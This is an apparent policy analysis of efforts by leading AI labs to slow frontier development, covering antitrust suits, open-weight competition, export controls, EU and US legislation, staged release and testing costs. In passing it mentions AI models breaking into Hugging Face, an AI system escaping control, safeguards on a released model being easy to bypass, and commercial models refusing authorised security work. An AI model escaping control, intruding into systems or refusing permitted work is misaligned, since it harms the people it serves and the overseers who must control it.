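*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to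 collaborate on AI safety*). It is hard to imagine twenty companies responding so quickly, so this is good evidence that a small group can start to coordinate.

It is much weaker evidence that a small group will slow down. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported on December 8 that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed on how to measure progress and when to slow down. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. The White House Accord, which several of the companies signed in late September, is voluntary.

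Sharing data also carries a risk. Companies need the data to check that others are keeping an agreement, but in the model, a race is usually more dangerous when each company knows where the others stand. If the talks fail, OpenAI and Anthropic will each know better how close the other is.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic had earlier dismissed the idea of pausing by itself, saying this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

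At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss. The gap between 14 days and 60 is more informative. Anthropic apparently thinks a longer wait is safer, but won't accept one until its competitors have to wait as well.

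### How open-weight followers shorten a pause

An agreement among the leaders could still help, because each would have to worry less about the others. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.6 in the model, everyone knows this, and *e* is 1. The leader is only 0.05 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 95 percent. If the top two merge or fully trust each other, their lead over the third developer is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. If the third developer then reaches 0.8, the risk rises to 80 percent.

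The third developer could be an open-weight company such as Moonshot. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months. If their developers kept going at the same speed, a two-month pause by the leaders would halve that gap, and a four-month pause would close it. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would close half to three quarters of the gap if it delayed the leaders' next models by the full amount. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with their previous models while they waited.

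A pause would also cost the leaders revenue, because customers would have less reason to pay once free models caught up. The first company to leave the agreement could win those customers back.

Followers might also slow down during a pause, though. If they rely heavily on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, they will have fewer new answers to train on when the leaders stop releasing better models. Each month of pause would then shorten the lead by less than a month. Nobody outside the open-weight developers knows how much of their progress depends on distillation, so nobody can say with confidence how long the leaders could pause without losing their lead.

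Open weights also help more people join the race. A start-up can begin with K3 instead of training a model from scratch, and use it to write code and run experiments. The start-up still needs a great many chips to reach the frontier.

### Developers outside an American agreement

A US agreement would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. One signer of the July letter wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the White House has not wanted the United States to lose its edge over China. A president who thinks a pause would give China the lead has a strong reason to oppose one.

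Banning open weights would not solve this, because Chinese developers could keep training models without releasing them. American companies can test K3.1 Pro to estimate how close Moonshot is to them, but they would have to guess about a secret model.

Amodei wants the US to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. These aims conflict. In the model, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead grows, which chip controls might achieve, but fewer when the follower has more to fear from losing. If the controls doubled both America's lead and Chinese developers' enmity, the leader would be no safer than before.

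Some cooperation may still be possible, since an AI system that escaped control would threaten both the United States and China. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

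### Whether a slowdown is a cartel

Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly can save money on research while customers keep paying the same price. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent this. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. They argue that the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and they want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

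Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

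They object that private companies made the decision among themselves. They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The continuing disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic over when to slow down may help the companies in court because it suggests that the two never agreed on a limit, but that is less reassuring to people who hoped for one.

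Other critics focus on who would benefit. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, so an agreement that held every company back equally would leave it in the lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Lawfare article argues instead that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages useful cooperation on safety and that policymakers should offer clearer protection. According to Constantin, the companies could not request an individual exemption in the EU, which stopped granting them in 2004.

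Looking at which activities the companies slow down would help to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the company's use of a new model in its own research, but the company can still sell the model. A cartel would have little reason to adopt such a rule. An agreement to withhold finished models from customers while using them internally would look much more like a cartel. It would also do nothing about the risk that worries Amodei most, which is AI systems building more capable ones inside the companies.

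Open-weight models can catch up when the leading companies slow down. This protects customers from a cartel, because they could switch to a free model if the leaders slowed down merely to save money. It also shortens a safety pause, so anyone who wants the leaders to pause for a year has to hold the followers back too, which would leave customers without a comparable alternative.

A law could set the limit in public and let courts review it, which would answer the plaintiffs' main objection. Amodei's November essay outlines such a law, with speed limits on AI that improves itself. In September, President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation, and he has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

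## Rules and forms of release between fully open and fully closed

So far the Trump administration has preferred voluntary testing to a law, and it has reportedly left open-weight models out of the tests. European law treats some open models more leniently than closed ones, and members of Congress have proposed rules that could cover both. Developers have also found ways to share a model without immediately publishing its weights.

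### Voluntary testing in the United States

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

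The order does not mention open weights. It states that nothing in this programme authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

The testing framework that followed in August does treat open models differently. Officials showed it to large AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it, so outsiders know only what people at the briefings have told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, though it does not clearly define the last two criteria. It also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who gave a similar account. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess,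 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open models made by US companies.

The difference matters little while the tests are voluntary, because Moonshot has no reason to seek the US government's approval. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The framework's text was still secret in mid-October, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

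The exemption could help or hurt open-weight developers. They avoid a wait of up to 30 days, a quarter of their four-month lag. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models and don't know whether they could submit their own. The fear is reasonable, since worries about security and compliance already deter some developers from using open models. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for the same tests would ease much of that fear.

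### The debate over banning Chinese models

US officials considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Two security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered requiring US companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four measures.

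In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). K3's release a month later revived the idea of a ban. Axios warned that a ban could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

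That accusation fits badly with Amodei's public opposition to a ban, but Axios is probably right about the effect. Without Chinese models, American customers would have fewer companies to choose from, and the best remaining open model would be about twice as far behind the frontier.

By November officials were discussing a milder plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, said it runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and uses the Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate.

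Disclosure would keep the models legal, but a company that feared bad publicity might pay more for a closed one. Disclosure would also help customers, who can't always tell from a product's name where its model came from. For example, Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is built on a version of Kimi. As of November 20, the US had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over these models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to prevent such measures.

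Beijing could also cut off the supply. In July Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for "security and controllability", and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open models. If Beijing stopped new releases, American customers would lose much the same competition as under a US ban, and Congress could not restore it.

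### What export controls can reach

Export controls work when a government can find the person making a transfer and forbid it. They can work for advanced chips because few companies make them and each chip has to be shipped to its buyer. Officials can also regulate a hosted model through its provider, because users need the provider to answer every request. But someone who has already downloaded a model's weights can run it without any further help from its developer or a host.

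An American rule from January 2025 restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded weights that developers had published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Controlling the export of open models would require developers to check who was downloading them. Just Security says this would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

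Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government can restrict hosting, for example, though inside the US it would probably need something like the supply-chain rules that Commerce drafted. Few companies can run K3 themselves, so ordering American cloud companies to stop serving it would cut off most US customers. People with their own chips or a foreign host could keep using it, and a similar order would hardly affect a model small enough to run on a laptop. Such orders would therefore work best against the largest open models, which worry officials most and also compete most with the leading companies.

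Restricting access to chips is one way to slow the development of the next model. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving customers in China must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

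The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls control of computing power the only realistically enforceable option. But chip controls will also leave OpenAI and Anthropic with one less rival if they keep Moonshot from training a good successor to K3, although people can still use the copies of K3 they already have. In the short run, the controls may encourage open release, since a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese developers let other companies run their models.

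### The European exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties for developers who publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence. These developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary, which most open-weight developers leave out.

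The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to evaluate such a model, test it with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open, as Tse and colleagues note. Open-weight developers find it harder to report incidents because they can't see what most users do.

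A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the European line after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably near or above the line. Even below the line, K3 might not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires large hosts to seek a separate agreement. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, falls below the line. The exemption helps smaller open developers but does little for those closest to competing with OpenAI.

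According to Tse and colleagues, under the EU's code of practice, people who adapt an open model take on its developer's duties if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hospital that adapts Qwen to summarise its notes probably wouldn't take on these duties, but a company that trains K3 to be much better at hacking might.

### Three proposals in Congress

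Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later "substantial modification". The definition does not distinguish between open and closed models.

The bill's compute threshold is ten times higher than Europe's. By the same estimate, K3 would reach it only after training on 160 trillion tokens, about ten times what Moonshot used for K2. A bill meant to cover frontier models may therefore miss K3, the open model that caused such alarm in Washington that month. Distillation makes this more likely, because it lets a developer get more ability from less computation.

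The July version would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that made it (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). Such an order could stop a closed model within hours, as the June letter did. For an open model, the order could stop the developer from distributing the weights but could not delete copies already downloaded, so a regulator would have to act before publication.

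Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

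Rules like these would burden open models more than closed ones, even if the wording were the same for both. An official can change course after approving a closed model, but approval of an open model is permanent, so a cautious official will want stronger evidence before granting it. Liability would also be a greater burden for a developer that can't monitor or repair its users' copies, unless the law says when responsibility passes to someone who has modified the model. Tse and colleagues regard that question as unsettled, and Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent for holding the developer of an open model negligent.

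Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests for market access. This would preserve more competition than a ban, because Chinese models that passed could stay on the market. An American approval scheme might also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include the protections that speech receives. American courts usually expect clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review when officials license speech.

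### Vetted users, delays and private inspection

Anthropic chose which defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. By July, officials were dictating who got the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

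A company's list may favour large customers, which official involvement could correct. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. But this involvement also gives the government more influence over which businesses get a head start.

This kind of access does little to increase competition among AI suppliers, because members can't host the model themselves or undercut Anthropic's price. Members can examine their own software thoroughly, but they can study the model only on Anthropic's terms. The arrangement does keep misuse under control, because Anthropic can cut off a member that breaks the rules.

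Mishcon de Reya favours tiered access with real accountability over a choice between unrestricted local models and a "walled garden". The firm says running open weights locally is now the only reliable way to do some authorised security work, because commercial models refuse it. Vetted access would have to allow this work before it could replace open models for defenders.

A developer could instead let approved users download the weights. Those users could examine the model's internal workings and keep running it if the developer withdrew it. But any of them could also leak the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. If each of 100 recipients independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent.

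Delayed publication gives everyone the weights eventually. Moonshot waited only eleven days with K3. A long delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it can remove most of the competitive benefit. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so if OpenAI published each model a year after putting it on sale, the model would be about eight months behind the best open one, and few customers would want it for its ability. Researchers would still gain, because they could check what OpenAI had said about the model and study faults that its successors might share. They would have to trust OpenAI to keep its promise to publish, and Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark shows how quickly a company can change its policy.

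A developer can let auditors inspect a model without publishing its weights. Auditors with full access can learn as much as people who download the weights, but customers get no alternative supplier. This option therefore suits people who worry mainly about secret loyalties or hidden dangers, but does little for those who worry about prices and dependence. The developer decides who may inspect the model unless a law gives auditors that right.

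### Staged release in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Staged release starts with vetted users and ends with published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for making such decisions.

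Tse and colleagues ask a developer to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They want stricter limits for open models because publishing weights increases the risk on the first two.

They also want developers to test an open model after altering it as a well-resourced attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Some methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

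The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable with enough safeguards | Releases in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or sells access while deciding about the weights |
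| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends release and evaluates the model again |

The framework is stricter than most open-weight developers' practice, but each developer applies it to its own models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four considerations together instead of testing each one separately, and they accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that competes by publishing weights has a reason to rate a model green when an outsider would rate it yellow.

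GLM-5.3 also shows the limits of the yellow zone. Its staged release gave some defenders time to prepare, but the published model's safeguards were still easy to bypass.

If a developer later decides that a published model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask others for help. Tse and colleagues want sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope to do more of the oversight, including checking identities and monitoring use. These sites could remove dangerous versions that a developer can't reach. But that would give a few platforms more control over open models, the kind of dependence that Lee and colleagues found in local AI.

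The framework leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI system because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They describe the evidence fairly, but open release could plausibly make a loss of control harder to stop. OpenAI could pause its own work after its models broke into Hugging Face, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that behaved the same way.

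### Testing costs and small developers

A fixed testing cost hurts small developers most. If a thorough safety test cost $2 million, it would add about 1 percent to the estimated $170 million cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, but 20 percent to the cost of a $10 million project. Testing every small adaptation would be impractical. Even at $1,000 per model, testing the 851,000 models in the study of Hugging Face downloads would cost $851 million.

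Most proposals therefore exempt some developers. The FRONTIER Act places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A related draft, the Great American AI Act, sets a revenue floor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares this floor with state laws that apply a revenue test only to "large" frontier developers. Anthropic proposes an exemption based on what a model can do.

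| Basis of the exemption | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Great American AI Act draft: $50 million | A small company can publish a dangerous model |
| Training computation | FRONTIER Act: 10^26 operations | Better methods and distillation put more ability below the line |
| Ability | Anthropic's proposal | Someone has to test a model to find out whether it is exempt |

A model's ability is the best basis for rules because it is most directly related to the danger, and the cost of testing it can be kept down. The British institute's simulated attack costs less than $50 a run with an open model. A regulator could start with cheap tests like this and require expensive, worst-case tests only for models that did well.

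Mishcon de Reya calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone. That is sensible, since Anthropic would gain from a threshold just below K3 and Moonshot from one just above it. The threshold should also depend on the harm a model could do, not only on its distance from the frontier. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter measures for models well below the frontier, but a model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be just as dangerous after a closed model became better at it.

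The hardest case is a small company with a very capable model. Reflection AI, an American start-up, publishes an open-weight model called Beam, and a successor close to the frontier would need the full test. A government could pay for that test, as Britain pays for its institute's work, so that the cost did not keep the company out of the market. If the model failed the test, customers would lose a competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic, but exempting the company because it is small would leave them exposed to the same danger.
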